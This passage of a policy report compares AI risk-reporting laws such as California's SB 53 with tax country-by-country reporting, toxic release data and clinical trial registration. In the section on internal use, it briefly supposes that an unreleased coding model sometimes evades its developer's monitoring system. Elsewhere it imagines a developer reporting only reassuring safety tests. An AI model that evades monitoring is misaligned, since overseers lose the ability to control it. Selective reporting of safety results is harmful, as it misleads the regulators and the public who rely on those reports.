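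The most heated argument about double counting is over an older source, the US Bureau of Economic Analysis (BEA) surveys of American multinationals. In these surveys, a holding company must record its share of a subsidiary's profit as "equity income", even if it receives no dividend. *Double counting accounting* (Blouin and Robinson, 2020) found that equity income made up $681 billion of the $1,016 billion in net income that foreign affiliates reported for 2016. Almost 80% of the equity income was in tax havens, where groups often put their holding companies.

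Blouin and Robinson reran a study by the economist Kimberly Clausing, who had estimated that profit shifting cost the United States between $77 billion and $111 billion in tax revenue in 2012. Their corrected estimate was $10 billion.

The profits column included equity income, which distorted the calculation in three places. Clausing's method, applied to revised survey data, gave a loss equal to 42% of US corporate tax revenue. Removing equity income from the profits cut this to 13%. Profit is also the denominator of the effective tax rate, so the inflated profits had made the havens' tax rates look too low. Correcting those rates as well reduced the loss to about 6%. Clausing had used the same figures to estimate how strongly companies respond to tax rates, and correcting that estimate too reduced the loss to about 4%.

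Clausing (2019) objected that subtracting equity income seems to miss some of the profit that companies shift from one foreign country to another. Blouin and Robinson answer that equity income is no more likely to have been shifted out of a foreign country than out of the United States. Blouin and Robinson have the better case on the survey data, because the same profit appears there in two countries, a problem the BEA now warns researchers about.

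The country-by-country reports are harder to judge. Blouin and Robinson cite an estimate by Thomas Horst and Alex Curatolo that 14% to 23% of the income in the American reports is double counted. Clausing (2020) thinks the problem is limited, at least for profits outside the United States. The American instructions exclude dividends from revenue, which implies that companies should exclude them from profit too. Companies also have little reason to exaggerate their profits in tax havens in a report that tax inspectors will read. Clausing leaves out stateless income and suspects most of the remaining error is in the profits reported for the United States.

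The figures for Bermuda suggest that Clausing is too optimistic. American companies reported $24.9 billion of profit there for 2016, while the corrected BEA survey shows a loss of $1.6 billion. Separate tax forms show that Bermudan subsidiaries received $23.95 billion in dividends from related companies that year. If the companies counted all of those dividends as profit, their remaining profit was less than $1 billion. However, the 2016 reports were the first American ones, and companies filed them voluntarily. Clausing's analysis uses the 2017 reports, when companies had more practice.

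Still, double counting cannot account for all of the apparent profit shifting. In the 2017 data, eleven havens had 56% of American companies' foreign profit but only 5.6% of their foreign employees. Even if half of the haven profit were duplicated dividends, the havens would still have more than a third of the remaining total. The size of profit shifting is uncertain, though, and a clearer instruction in 2015 would have prevented some of the dispute over it.

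In November 2019 the OECD told companies to exclude dividends from profit for financial years starting in 2020 or later. Companies still had to decide what counted as a dividend and how to treat equity income (their share of another group company's profit). Under the OECD's *Guidance on the Implementation of Country-by-Country Reporting* (2024), a company that receives a payment must classify it as the payer does in its accounts, and must exclude equity income as it would a dividend. These rules apply to financial years starting in 2025 or later, so companies that use the calendar year must file their first reports under them by the end of December 2026.

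The correction has made it harder to compare years. The OECD's *Country-by-country reporting statistics* (2025) show that the share of multinationals' profits in investment hubs (countries with very large inward foreign investment relative to their economies) fell from 31.9% in 2017 to 18.9% in 2022. The OECD says this may indicate less profit shifting, but warns that changes in guidance limit comparisons over time. The hubs' share of tax stayed at about 11%. That could happen if duplicated, untaxed dividends were no longer counted as profit, or if companies moved lightly taxed profits elsewhere, and readers can't tell these explanations apart from the published totals.

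### Pounds and harm

The Toxics Release Inventory has a precisely defined unit, the pound, but a pound of one chemical can do far more damage than a pound of another. The EPA developed the Risk-Screening Environmental Indicators (RSEI) model to track effects on health and the environment better than pounds alone can (EPA, 2024). The model's simplest result, called hazard, is the number of pounds multiplied by the chemical's toxicity weight. These weights range from 0.02 to 1.4 billion.

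Take an invented plant that releases a mild solvent with a weight of 1 and a metal compound with a weight of 10,000:

| | Weight | Pounds, year 1 | Hazard, year 1 | Pounds, year 2 | Hazard, year 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Solvent | 1 | 10,000 | 10,000 | 5,000 | 5,000 |
| Metal compound | 10,000 | 10 | 100,000 | 20 | 200,000 |
| Total | | 10,010 | 110,000 | 5,020 | 205,000 |

The plant has halved its releases by weight, but their hazard has risen by 86%, because releasing an extra ten pounds of the metal compound raises it far more than cutting 5,000 pounds of solvent lowers it.

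Hazard does not depend on whether anyone breathes the chemical. For the full RSEI score, the EPA multiplies the toxicity weight by the estimated dose people receive and the number of people exposed. If two plants have the same hazard and expose each person to the same dose, but one exposes ten times as many people, that plant's score is ten times as high.

The EPA has toxicity weights for over 400 of the more than 800 chemicals and chemical categories on the list. These account for 99% of reported pounds, so the gaps matter less for national totals than for a single plant. According to the EPA's *Technical Information*, a chemical without a weight gets a hazard score of zero. A plant can therefore lower its score by replacing a well-studied solvent with one whose toxicity nobody has measured. The weights are also not adjusted for how severe an effect is, or for chemicals that cause several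 kinds of harm. The scores are good for deciding which plants to look at first, but they do not show how many people a plant has made ill.

### When the estimate changes but the emissions don't

Weighting releases by toxicity can't correct errors in the number of pounds reported. When plants estimate their releases, different methods can give different amounts for the same chimney.

Suppose a plant uses a million pounds of a solvent each year and estimates its releases with a standard emission factor, a published estimate of the share that escapes. With a factor of 2%, it reports 20,000 pounds. The next year it adopts a newer factor of 1.5% and reports 15,000 pounds. Its reported releases fall by a quarter even though its operations have not changed.

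In a mass balance, the plant subtracts the amount of the chemical that left in products and waste from the amount that came in, and reports the difference as its release. A small error in either amount can cause a large error in the reported release, because the release is a small difference between two large numbers. If 100,000 pounds came in and the plant estimates that 95,000 left in the product, it reports 5,000 pounds. If that estimate is 1% too high, the true release is about 5,940 pounds, or 19% more than reported.

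On Form R, plants give a code for the method behind each release figure, such as monitoring, mass balance or emission factors. Readers can see when a plant switches from an emission factor to monitoring, but not when it swaps one published factor for another, because the code stays the same. Changes of method can also penalise careful companies, since a plant that installs monitors and discovers a leak will report higher emissions than a neighbour that relies on an old factor. An AI developer that looks harder for incidents faces the same problem, so ranking companies by raw incident counts will reward those that look less hard.

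### What a text box leaves open

A sponsor who registers a trial of an anxiety drug might enter "anxiety" as the primary outcome. That seems clear enough until someone has to calculate it. Deborah Zarin, who then ran ClinicalTrials.gov, and her colleagues described four levels of detail in the *New England Journal of Medicine* in 2011. With the time of measurement, this makes five things a sponsor must specify:

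| Level | What the sponsor must choose | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Domain | The aspect of health | Anxiety |
| Instrument | The test or scale | Hamilton Anxiety Rating Scale |
| Metric | The figure taken from each participant | Change from the start of the trial |
| Way of summarising | How to combine participants into a group result | Share whose score fell by at least 50% |
| Time point | When to measure | 12 weeks |

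If a trial's registry entry lists its outcome only as "anxiety", that word covers 72 different results, given three possible scales, two metrics, four ways of summarising and three time points. The sponsor can pick the best result after seeing the data, and so switch outcomes without visibly changing the entry.

Vague entries also prevent readers from comparing results, even when sponsors are honest. One drug could lower every patient's score by 6 points, while another lowers half the patients' scores by 12 points and does nothing for the rest. The average change is 6 points for both drugs. If the sponsors instead report the share of patients whose scores fell by at least 10 points, the result is 0% for the first drug and 50% for the second. Both measures are legitimate, but a reader who has the average for one drug and the share for the other cannot tell which drug works better, or whether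 they differ at all.

Zarin and her colleagues found that registry entries varied widely in how much of this detail they contained. In a 2009 study in *JAMA*, Sylvain Mathieu and colleagues looked up the registry entries for 323 published trials in cardiology, rheumatology and gastroenterology. For 39 of the trials, or 12%, the entry gave no primary outcome or an unclear one. This figure understates how often outcomes can't be compared, because a clear outcome can still lack a metric or a way of summarising it.

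ClinicalTrials.gov prompts sponsors for the time point of each outcome by giving it a separate field, alongside the title and description. Sponsors put the metric and the method of summarising the data in the free-text description, if they mention them at all. When they post results, they must select the type of each figure from a list, such as mean, median or count, and state its unit. The registry therefore collects its most structured information at the end of the trial, when it is too late to stop sponsors from choosing their methods to suit the data.

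Under SB 53, a large AI developer could write that it assessed its model for cyberattack risk and found the risk acceptable, without reporting how it measured the risk or what the results were.

### Writing the form

Drafters should define what each unit includes and excludes, and test the definition before it becomes law. They could give several companies the same invented set of accounts, including a chain of dividends, and check whether they all report the same number. The rules should cover even trivial details. For example, the OECD's guidance requires amounts to be written in full, so that a company doesn't enter 123,456,789 as 123,457 and appear a thousand times smaller than it is.

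A company should also state its method by choosing from a list and naming the exact version of the factor, test or software it used. If the method has changed since the last report, the company should estimate how much of the change in the figure is due to the new method. Using the same method every year doesn't by itself make a company's figures comparable with those of other companies. For the country-by-country report, a group may use its statutory accounts, regulatory accounts, internal management accounts or the data it consolidates for its group accounts, provided it uses the same source each year. This helps an official follow one group over time, but two groups may use different sources.

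Totals need a denominator, such as production, to be comparable. Form R requires a plant to compare its production, or another suitable measure of activity, with the previous year's. If releases fall by 10% while output falls by 30%, the plant is emitting 29% more per unit. Drafters also have to define the denominator. In Clausing's 2017 data, the effective tax rate of American companies in Germany was 22% among profitable companies and 70% with loss-making ones included. Losses reduce total profit but not the tax that profitable companies pay, so the second figure makes German taxes look far higher than they were. For AI incidents, the denominator might be the number of requests or hours of use, depending on the kind of harm.

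Each report should give the version number of the form and of whatever it describes. The EPA's list of toxic chemicals and the set of industries that must report have both grown, so a rise in the national total may mean only that more plants report more substances. The EPA has based some trend figures on just a core set of chemicals and the original industries. A developer that updates a model every few weeks needs to say which version it tested, or customers may read about a model that is no longer on sale.

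Machine-readable files make comparison easier, and Illinois is right to require them for summaries of AI risk assessments. But every cell in such a file can still contain a paragraph of prose, which is hard to compare, so the measures have to be defined first.

When a definition changes, companies should report at least one year under both the old and new definitions and, where they have the records, restate earlier years. Without such a rule, different organisations correct earlier figures in different ways. According to an analysis published by the OECD, British officials estimated the dividends included in their 2017 statistics and removed them, while the OECD's Dutch profit figures are corrected for dividends only from 2018 to 2022. *A 500-billion-dollar decision for the world* (Schultz, 2026), written for the campaign group Tax Justice Network, applies its own correction to 2016 to 2019.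 The original figures should stay available next to the restated ones, so that a company can't use a restatement to hide an embarrassing year.

### Standardizing before the field has settled

There are reasonable arguments for not prescribing measures to AI developers yet. Their tests change every year, partly because models start to pass the old ones. If a legislature wrote today's tests into law, developers could still be reporting near-perfect scores on them in 2030. Companies also work to improve their results on an official measure whether or not it is a good one, as polluters did when newspapers ranked them by pounds of pollution. And mistakes in a reporting form are slow to fix: correcting the treatment of dividends in tax reports has taken a decade, even though the OECD had recognised the problem by 2019 and had a simple remedy.

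But a later law can't fully recover the information lost by waiting. Researchers can only estimate the dividends hidden in the 2016 to 2019 tax data, and a developer that never recorded how it ran a test in 2026 won't be able to reconstruct those details in 2030. The case for delay also depends on companies converging on good measures by themselves, which seems optimistic because each developer has an interest in using the measure that makes it look best.

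One solution, drawn from the older databases, is to collect the components of a measure separately, without fixing the formula for combining them. Because plants report each chemical separately, the EPA could develop toxicity weights later and apply them to earlier reports. It could not have done so if Congress had required only total pounds per plant, or a single danger score based on the science of 1986. Similarly, Blouin and Robinson could correct the BEA survey because the agency publishes equity income as a separate item. The country-by-country table, however, has no column for dividends, so nobody outside the company can subtract them reliably.

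A law on frontier AI could already specify which details developers must report about each test: the model version, the name and version of the test, the number of attempts, the settings, who ran it and how they calculated the score. Developers would attach the individual results wherever these are safe to share. None of this requires agreement on which test best measures danger. The law could also require developers to report the inputs to their estimates of training compute alongside the total.

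A small set of common tests could come later, each with an expiry date so that someone has to decide whether it is still worth reporting. An agency can add or drop tests faster than a legislature can. New York's new office has the general rule-making power to try this, while California's legislature would probably have to amend SB 53 first.

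## Choosing between public and confidential reporting

After deciding what companies must report, drafters must decide who may read it. The best evidence on this choice comes from tax. Multinationals have filed confidential country-by-country reports with tax authorities since 2016. EU banks have had to publish a similar table since 2014, and other large companies are now starting to do so. Researchers can therefore study how companies behave when only officials see the figures and what changes when the public can see them too.

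### When only tax officials read the reports

The effects of the confidential reports are unusually easy to study because companies just below the €750 million revenue threshold don't have to file them but face much the same economy and tax laws. In *Does Private Country-by-Country Reporting Deter Tax Avoidance and Income Shifting?*, Joshi (2020) used the threshold to compare EU multinationals between 2010 and 2018. Effective tax rates rose by 1 to 2 percentage points among companies that had to file. However, the profits of their subsidiaries in low-tax countries did not change significantly over the first three years, and Joshi found signs of less profit shifting only from 2018.

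*The Impact of Country-by-Country Reporting on Corporate Tax Avoidance* (Hugger, 2019) used a difference-in-differences design to study more than 11,000 companies from almost 100 countries. The effective tax rates of companies that had to file country-by-country reports rose by about one percentage point relative to those of the other companies, but the total tax they paid did not rise.

Both results can be true because the effective tax rate is tax divided by profit. A company that pays 24 in tax on a profit of 100 has a rate of 24%. If its profit falls to 96 and it still pays 24, its rate rises to 25%, but the government collects no more tax. Hugger suggests that companies reduced their economic activity and used past losses to lower their tax bills, but does not regard this explanation as settled. He also found that subsidiaries' profits became less sensitive to local tax rates, which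 suggests that companies shifted less profit. The response was stronger among companies whose risk of detection had risen most.

Tuinsma, De Witte and colleagues (2023), in *Effects of Corporate Transparency on Tax Avoidance*, found a much larger effect. They used a regression discontinuity design, which looks for a jump in the outcome at a threshold. The effective tax rates of EU multinationals jumped by 5 to 6 percentage points at the €750 million threshold.

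Nearly all of this increase came from companies that already had low tax rates but had no subsidiaries in tax havens. Among low-taxed companies with haven subsidiaries, the increase was much smaller and only weakly significant. As expected, companies with above-average tax rates did not respond. Tuinsma and colleagues conclude that the added risk of detection was too small to outweigh what the most aggressive companies gain from havens.

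They also estimate that the reports might raise €26 billion a year, but warn against relying too much on the exact figure. The warning is justified because the calculation applies an effect measured near the threshold to the profits of every covered company in their sample, including much larger ones.

### Why the estimates differ

The gap between one point and six arises partly because the studies measure different things. A regression discontinuity design measures the effect on companies with revenue close to €750 million. Hugger's figure is an average that includes giant companies, whose tax planning the authorities probably already understood before 2016, so officials would learn less from a new report on them. His sample also includes purely domestic companies, which had little reason to respond. According to Tuinsma and colleagues, Joshi also found an effect of 5 to 6 points when she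 looked only at companies near the threshold, but with large standard errors.

The findings may also be mixed because companies respond differently in different countries. Doeleman, Langenmayr and Schindler (2024) argue that country-by-country reporting has opposite effects in low-tax and high-tax countries. The safest estimate for the average covered company is an increase of about one point. The effect could plausibly be larger for companies near the threshold, but Hugger found companies crowding just below it, which would distort a comparison there. Neither Joshi nor Tuinsma and colleagues found such crowding among European multinationals.

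### Moving staff to where the profits are

A company that reports large profits in a country where it has few employees can remove this warning sign by moving the profits to where its employees are, or by moving more employees into that country.

*Real Effects of Private Country-by-Country Disclosure* (De Simone and Olbert, 2021) found evidence of the second response. It studied European subsidiaries from 2012 to 2018 and looked separately at six countries with favourable tax regimes: Switzerland, Cyprus, Ireland, Luxembourg, Malta and the Netherlands. In these countries, the share of tangible assets in total assets rose by about 2 percentage points more at subsidiaries of companies that had to file country-by-country reports than at subsidiaries of companies that did not, or roughly €14 million to €16 million per subsidiary. Spending on staff rose by about 5% more, or €4.6 million. The increases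 elsewhere in Europe were smaller.

De Simone and Olbert found no change in the companies' total investment, which suggests that the companies moved it from other places. Their capital spending also became less responsive to investment opportunities. They closed subsidiaries, including some in tax havens, which simplified their structures. The OECD wanted companies' profits and activity to be in the same places, and these companies seem to have achieved that partly by moving the activity. The Irish government may welcome this, but it doesn't bring tax revenue back to Germany or France.

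### When banks had to publish

In a 2019 study, later published as *Financial Transparency to the Rescue* (2021), Overesch and Wolff compared multinational banks in Europe, which had to publish country-by-country figures, with banks that did not. The multinational banks' tax expense rose relative to that of the other banks, by 2.5 percentage points of profit according to Hugger's summary. Banks with significant activities in tax havens responded most.

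This is the tax studies' best evidence for publication, because confidential reporting hardly affected the companies that made heavy use of tax havens. But the bank reports also gave tax authorities information they had lacked, so the increase may owe as much to better-informed auditors as to public pressure. Banks were also unusually unpopular after the financial crisis, so publication may have less effect on other companies.

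*Does Public Country-by-Country Reporting Deter Tax Avoidance and Income Shifting?* (Joshi, Outslay and colleagues, 2020) found a less encouraging result for the same rule. According to Hugger's summary of an earlier version, the banks' financial subsidiaries shifted less profit, but their non-financial subsidiaries, which the rule did not cover, shifted more. There was little evidence that the banks avoided less tax overall.

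### When investors learned that confidential reports would become public

The EU's 2021 directive is a better test of the effect of publication. Tax authorities already had more detailed versions of the reports it requires companies to publish, so any response should come from publication itself.

Müller, Spengel and Weck (2024), in *How do investors value the publication of tax information?*, studied the share prices of 687 European companies after EU negotiators unexpectedly reached a deal on public tax reporting late on 1 June 2021. Over the next few days, the shares lost 0.48% to 0.65% relative to what the market's movement would predict, or €47 billion to €64 billion in total.

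The losses were larger for companies more exposed to public criticism, which suggests that investors expected them to avoid less tax. They were also larger for very profitable companies and for those that had previously revealed little about their business in each region, which suggests that investors feared competitors would learn something useful. Müller and colleagues could not say that one cause outweighed the other. The distinction matters to a legislator because extra tax benefits governments, while a lost commercial secret mostly benefits a rival. The estimate also depends on one date, as the early event studies of pollution data did.

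### Did companies change before they had to publish?

Companies had good reason to raise their tax payments before the first public reports appeared. Raphaëlle Soffe and Trevor Incerti tested whether they did, using the worldwide tax rates of listed European companies from 2019 to 2023. Their study has two 2026 versions, *Corporate Responses to the Threat of Public Shaming* (January) and *Anticipatory Effects of Corporate Tax Shaming* (March). The table gives the change in effective tax rates after 2021, in percentage points, relative to smaller companies in the same group. The ranges cover samples from different parts of Europe.

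| | January version | March version |
|---|---|---|
| Companies treated as covered | Revenue above €750 million at least once in 2019–2021 | The same, plus companies likely to reach that level within three years |
| All covered industries studied | +0.2 to +0.7, not significant | +1.2 to +1.6, mostly not significant |
| Energy and utilities | +7.6 to +8.8 | +8.8 to +9.8 |
| Real estate | +5.2 to +5.6, mostly not significant | +7.0 to +7.8, significant |
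| Banks, which are exempt | −6.8 to −9.0 | −6.8 to −9.0 |

Neither version shows a clear average effect, but this doesn't prove that publication has no effect. The main March estimate for EU companies is 1.55 points with a standard error of 1.04, so the data are compatible with anything from no effect to one of more than three points. Soffe and Incerti also left out technology, media and consumer companies, which include many of the most famous brands, because digital taxes and the pandemic had distorted their tax rates.

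The real estate result is fragile because it depends on so few companies. It became significant after the definition of a covered company changed, which added four property companies to the EU sample. The new definition is defensible, since three of the four had passed €750 million by 2024.

The energy result is statistically stronger but harder to interpret, because European governments imposed windfall taxes on energy companies in 2022, and more than 135 countries agreed in 2021 on a global minimum tax with the same €750 million threshold. When Soffe and Incerti added American companies to the comparison group to allow for the minimum tax, the energy effect fell to about 5 points. The effect remained when they removed companies that had paid windfall taxes. In both industries, the increase came mainly from companies with a published environmental and social rating, which Soffe and Incerti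 use as a sign that a company cares about its reputation.

Soffe and Incerti think exempt banks cut their tax payments because campaigners had turned to other industries. This explanation fits the findings that consumer-facing banks cut theirs by less and that the effect was strongest at the €750 million threshold. But the exempt banks still had to publish under the older rule, so their own duties had not changed. Interest rates also rose sharply in 2022 and 2023, which may have affected large and small banks differently.

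### The first public reports

*Comply, Refuse, or Defer* (Aliprandi, Cretu and Valuta, 2026) covers 164 reports from Romania by 144 multinationals. Romania applied the EU's tax reporting directive two years before most of the EU. Of the 160 groups with published Romanian figures for 2023, 128 had published none the year before, so the directive brought out new information. But only 20% of the 569 non-EU groups that probably had to report did so. Romania has no specific penalty for failing to publish.

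Of the published reports, 38% were incomplete. In 35 cases, the Romanian subsidiary said that its parent company had refused to supply figures for the rest of the group, which the directive allows. Apple's and Nestlé's reports covered only Romania for this reason. In another 21 cases, companies used the clause that lets them withhold commercially sensitive information for up to five years. Some argued that they would be at a disadvantage because rivals elsewhere didn't have to publish yet, and 11 promised full reports once the rules applied across the EU.

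Companies could follow the rules without showing which countries most of their business was in. In reports that gave figures for countries besides Romania, 71% of profits appeared in a single line for "other" countries. For an American company, this line usually includes the whole United States.

Later reports, which come from more countries, are no more complete. Fair Tax Mark, which certifies companies that it considers responsible taxpayers, had rated reports from 650 groups by the end of September 2026. In its *Public Country-by-Country Reporting (pCbCR)*, 54% of the groups are rated good or great, but about 40% disclosed figures for only one country, compared with 30% of the reports in the Romanian study. Only a handful of companies tended to improve after their first report. Spanish groups did far better than American ones. According to The Currency's *The €2bn Belfast family business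 keeping its Irish tax and profit figures*, only one of the first 22 groups to report in Ireland had used an exemption, and it was a Belfast commodities merchant rather than one of the American technology companies.

In Australia, companies instead send their public reports to the Australian Taxation Office (ATO), which posts them on a government data site, according to the ATO's *Public country-by-country (CBC) reporting*. This saves readers from searching hundreds of company websites, as Aliprandi and colleagues had to. The rules cover large multinationals with at least A$10 million in Australian income and require separate figures for about 40 jurisdictions, according to Bloomberg Government's *Australia Sets Guide for Public Country-Specific Tax Filings* (2026). The first reports were due on 30 June 2026, according to the ATO.

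A company that wants to withhold information from Australia's public country-by-country (CBC) tax reporting must apply to the tax commissioner. Under the ATO's *Public CBC reporting exemptions* (2026), the commissioner may grant a full or partial exemption for one reporting period at a time. The possible grounds are that disclosure would harm national security, breach another law or reveal commercially sensitive information, according to Bloomberg Law's *Australia Details Company Exemptions From Public Tax Reporting* (2025).

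It is too early to know whether the public reports will change how much tax companies pay. The evidence so far suggests that confidential reports work when the recipient can investigate and bill the company, and that publication adds most when people are already watching the company.

### What an AI developer tells California about its own use of a model

Under SB 53, large developers send Cal OES confidential summaries of catastrophic risk from the internal use of their models. Suppose a developer finds that an unreleased model, which its staff use to write code, can sometimes evade the company's monitoring system. The summary might describe how often this happened, which safeguard failed and how the company responded. The public can read how the developer plans to assess such risks in its framework, but cannot see what it found. Cal OES's yearly digest covers only incidents, not these summaries.

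There are two good reasons not to publish the whole summary. A thief could learn which safeguard failed and use that to steal the model, which is the harm the law is meant to prevent. Rivals could also learn how capable the next model is, though this commercial reason is much weaker once the model is on sale and anyone can test it.

Confidentiality may also make the summary more candid. An engineer who expects journalists to quote her report has a reason to leave out doubts and near misses, and the company's lawyers have a reason to remove them. The tax studies don't measure whether confidentiality increases candor. A confidential report can be evasive too, particularly if the recipient never asks follow-up questions.

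The main argument for publication is that outsiders find mistakes. Blouin and Robinson could show that profit-shifting estimates counted some income twice because the underlying items were public. Outsiders could check less of a summary of a model's internal use, because they can't repeat tests on a model they can't use. But they could notice if a developer stopped running a test or described the same safeguard differently to customers. Employees could compare the published account with what they had seen at work.

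Publication also puts a developer's reputation at stake. Frontier developers are constantly in the news, so they are more like the companies that responded to the EU directive than like an obscure manufacturer. But a few paragraphs about internal risk are harder to turn into a headline or a ranking than a tax rate, which is a single number that looks bad when it is low.

California can't easily repeat the success of confidential tax filing. A tax authority receives a standard table from every company, employs auditors and can demand money. Cal OES receives a summary that each developer writes in its own way, and the act does not make the agency an inspectorate. The EU's AI Office is closer to a tax authority, because it can request documents, evaluate a model and impose fines. A state that cannot build that capacity has a stronger case for publishing more.

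### Compelled speech and trade secrets in US law

The First Amendment restricts the government's power to make people speak, and companies can use it to challenge reporting rules. Courts are fairly lenient towards some rules that require commercial disclosures. In *Zauderer v. Office of Disciplinary Counsel* (1985), the Supreme Court allowed Ohio to require lawyers who advertised "no fee" cases to mention that a losing client might still owe costs. Under that ruling, a state may require a company to disclose "purely factual and uncontroversial information" about its own services if the requirement is reasonably related to the state's interest and not unduly burdensome.

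Disclosure laws outside that category can face a much stricter test. In *NIFLA v. Becerra* (2018), the Court ruled against a California law that made pregnancy clinics, many of them opposed to abortion, post a notice about state-funded services that included abortion. The notice fell outside the category because it was not about the clinics' own services and its subject was controversial.

Whether a rule makes companies state a fact or a judgement can decide a case. In *National Association of Manufacturers v. SEC* (2015), a federal appeals court struck down part of a rule on minerals that might finance armed groups in the Congo. The rule required companies to describe products as not found to be "conflict free", which the court said made them confess a kind of moral guilt. The court left in place the duties to investigate their supply chains and file reports.

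Two decisions by the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers California, are more worrying for AI laws. In *X Corp. v. Bonta* (2024), the court found that California probably could not make social media companies report how they defined and handled categories such as hate speech and disinformation. In *NetChoice v. Bonta* (2024), it considered a law that made online businesses assess whether their services might harm children and give those assessments to the state on request. The court found that requiring the assessments was probably unconstitutional even though they were confidential, so confidentiality doesn't remove the First Amendment problem.

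A developer could argue that SB 53 likewise forces it to give an opinion about speculative harms. California could answer that the act concerns product hazards and requires developers to summarise assessments made under their own frameworks, not to take a position in a political dispute. California seems to have the better argument on test results, dates and incidents, but its argument is less secure on a general judgement about whether a catastrophe is likely. This is another reason to ask for the specific details that make tests comparable, since courts are more likely to treat those details as facts.

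In *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984), the Supreme Court held that trade secrets in a company's pesticide test data could be property, and that the government might owe compensation if it released data it had promised to keep secret. But Monsanto had no such claim for data it submitted after Congress had announced that they could become public. A legislature that might want to publish AI reports later should therefore say so before it collects them.

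Advance notice may not always be enough. In *Philip Morris v. Reilly* (2002), another appeals court blocked a Massachusetts law that would have let the state publish the ingredients of each cigarette brand. xAI made both the trade secret and the compelled speech arguments when it sued California in December 2025 over AB 2013, the state's law on training data summaries.

### Publishing part of a report

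Drafters can make a report public but let companies black out passages and explain why, as the American AI laws do. In Romania, such explanations were often missing. The EU's template has a section for omitted information, but 75 of the 164 reports that Aliprandi and colleagues read lacked it. Of those 75, 27 were also limited in scope, so readers couldn't tell whether the company had lawfully grouped countries together or withheld information without saying so. Companies should have to list what they removed from each report or state that they removed nothing.

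The company shouldn't be the only judge of what stays secret. In Australia's system, an official decides what a company may withhold, and the permission expires. This would take more work, but it is manageable when there are only a few AI developers. An official who has the full text can also see whether a passage marked as a security risk is merely embarrassing to the company.

Delayed publication suits commercial secrets. The EU's five-year limit would be far too long for AI, because a company might retire a model well before the report on it appeared. A better rule would require publication when the model goes on sale, or after a fixed period, such as a year, if it never does. Security details need a different test, because a weakness may still be dangerous after the model's release.

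Aggregated summaries work best when many companies report. The OECD can publish useful totals for American multinationals because there are hundreds of them. If only three AI developers report, any two can combine their figures and subtract them from the published total to find the third's. An agency that removes enough detail to prevent this may leave the public with nothing useful.

A law could let vetted researchers read confidential reports. The EU's Digital Services Act has a similar scheme for very large online platforms. A regulator approves researchers who are independent of commercial interests and can protect the data, and the platform must then give them access for approved research on systemic risks. SB 53 has no equivalent. If a state created one, the agency should be able to remove dangerous details from the researchers' publications, but the developer should not be able to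 veto their conclusions.

For the summaries on internal use, these methods could be combined as follows:

| Part of the summary | Main risk of publishing it | Who could read it |
|---|---|---|
| Date of the assessment, risks covered and whether an outsider took part | Very little | Everyone, at once |
| Whether the model crossed one of the developer's capability thresholds | Rivals learn how far an unreleased model has progressed | The authority at once; everyone on the model's release, or after a year |
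| Test methods and detailed results | Depends on the test: some results could help an attacker | The authority and vetted researchers at once; everyone when it is safe |
| Unrepaired weaknesses in monitoring or security | Attackers could use them | The authority only, with a regular review of whether secrecy is still necessary |

Publishing the information in the first row would place almost no burden on developers. It would let outsiders see whether a company that uses powerful models internally is assessing the risks at all, which SB 53 does not guarantee.

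## Recording the questions before the results are known

A report can be public, comparable and accurate in every figure, and still mislead because the company decided what to include after seeing the results. Medicine has the longest experience with this problem. A drug company usually runs several trials of a drug and measures many things in each, so it has many results to choose from. Trial registries are meant to make the company choose what to report before it sees the results.

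### How a useless drug can look successful

Researchers usually call a result statistically significant if chance alone would produce a difference at least that large less than 5% of the time. Suppose a trial tests a drug that does nothing and measures 20 independent outcomes. Each outcome has a 95% chance of showing no significant difference, so the chance that all 20 do is 0.95^20, or about 36%, which leaves a 64% chance of at least one false positive. With five outcomes that chance is 23%, and with ten it is 40%.

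Half of these false alarms would make the drug look harmful, so the chance of at least one false result in the drug's favor among the 20 is closer to 40%. Outcomes in real trials also tend to be correlated, which lowers the chance further. But a vague outcome such as "anxiety" gives the company more chances to find one.

Outcome switching means reporting different outcomes from those registered in advance, without saying so. It is one form of p-hacking, which *Big little lies* (2023) defines broadly as anything a researcher does to make a non-significant result significant.

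Publication bias occurs when whole trials are published or withheld depending on their results. If a company runs 40 trials of a useless drug, each measuring one outcome, on average one will show a significant benefit by chance. If the company publishes only that trial, doctors will see one success and no failures. An AI developer that ran many safety tests and reported only the reassuring ones would mislead its readers in the same way.

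### What registration adds

A sponsor that registers in advance has to name its primary outcome before it has any results. It can still measure 19 other outcomes, but readers know which result to look at, and the chance of a false alarm on that one is back to 5%. If the sponsor never publishes results, outsiders can see that they are missing. Absolutely Maybe, a blog about research methods, credits the researcher Isabelle Boutron with the phrase "collective accountability" for this kind of tracking.

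Medical journals required this before American law did. The International Committee of Medical Journal Editors, whose members include several leading journals, announced that they would publish trials that started in July 2005 or later only if the sponsor had registered them before enrolling patients. The later federal law is slightly looser because it allows registration up to 21 days after enrollment begins.

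### Heart trials before and after 2000

*Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased* (Kaplan and Irvin, 2015) covers 55 large trials of drugs and dietary supplements for heart disease, all funded by the US National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute (NHLBI). Of the 30 trials published before 2000, 17 found a significant benefit on the primary outcome, compared with 2 of the 25 published from 2000 onwards. All of the later trials were registered on ClinicalTrials.gov before publication, and none of the earlier ones were.

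However, a trial can be registered before publication but after it has started. According to the study's list, funding for 18 of the 25 later trials began before 2000, the year the registry opened, so many of them must have been registered after they started enrolling patients. They may still have been registered before anyone knew the results, but the registry can't have fixed their choice of outcomes from the start.

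Many other things changed around 2000, and Kaplan and Irvin do not claim that registration caused the drop. The table lists the main explanations and how they could be told apart.

| Explanation | Evidence in the study | What would help to separate it from the others |
|---|---|---|
| Registration stopped investigators from picking the best outcome | 12 of the 25 later trials had a significant benefit on some other cardiovascular outcome | Finding the original protocols of the early trials and checking whether the published outcome was the planned one |
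| Later trials used tougher comparisons | 60% of early trials and 64% of later ones compared the treatment with a placebo | Little more is needed, as the shares are so similar |
| Better routine care left less room for improvement | Heart patients' outcomes kept improving | Comparing registered and unregistered trials of the same treatment in the same years |
| Fewer good drugs remained to be tested | Approvals of new heart drugs fell from about 1998, but regulators had already approved the treatments in these trials | Comparing trials of the same drug before and after registration |
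| The funder took more control | The NHLBI was directly involved in nearly 80% of later trials, while outside investigators had started most of the early ones | Comparing registered and unregistered trials with the same degree of NHLBI involvement |
| Later trials measured harder outcomes | About half the early trials used measures such as blood pressure or artery width; most later ones counted deaths, heart attacks and similar events | Comparing only trials that counted such events |

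Among trials on the study's list whose main outcome was death or another clinical event, the share that showed a benefit fell from 7 of 14 to 1 of 21. A shift toward such outcomes therefore doesn't explain the drop.

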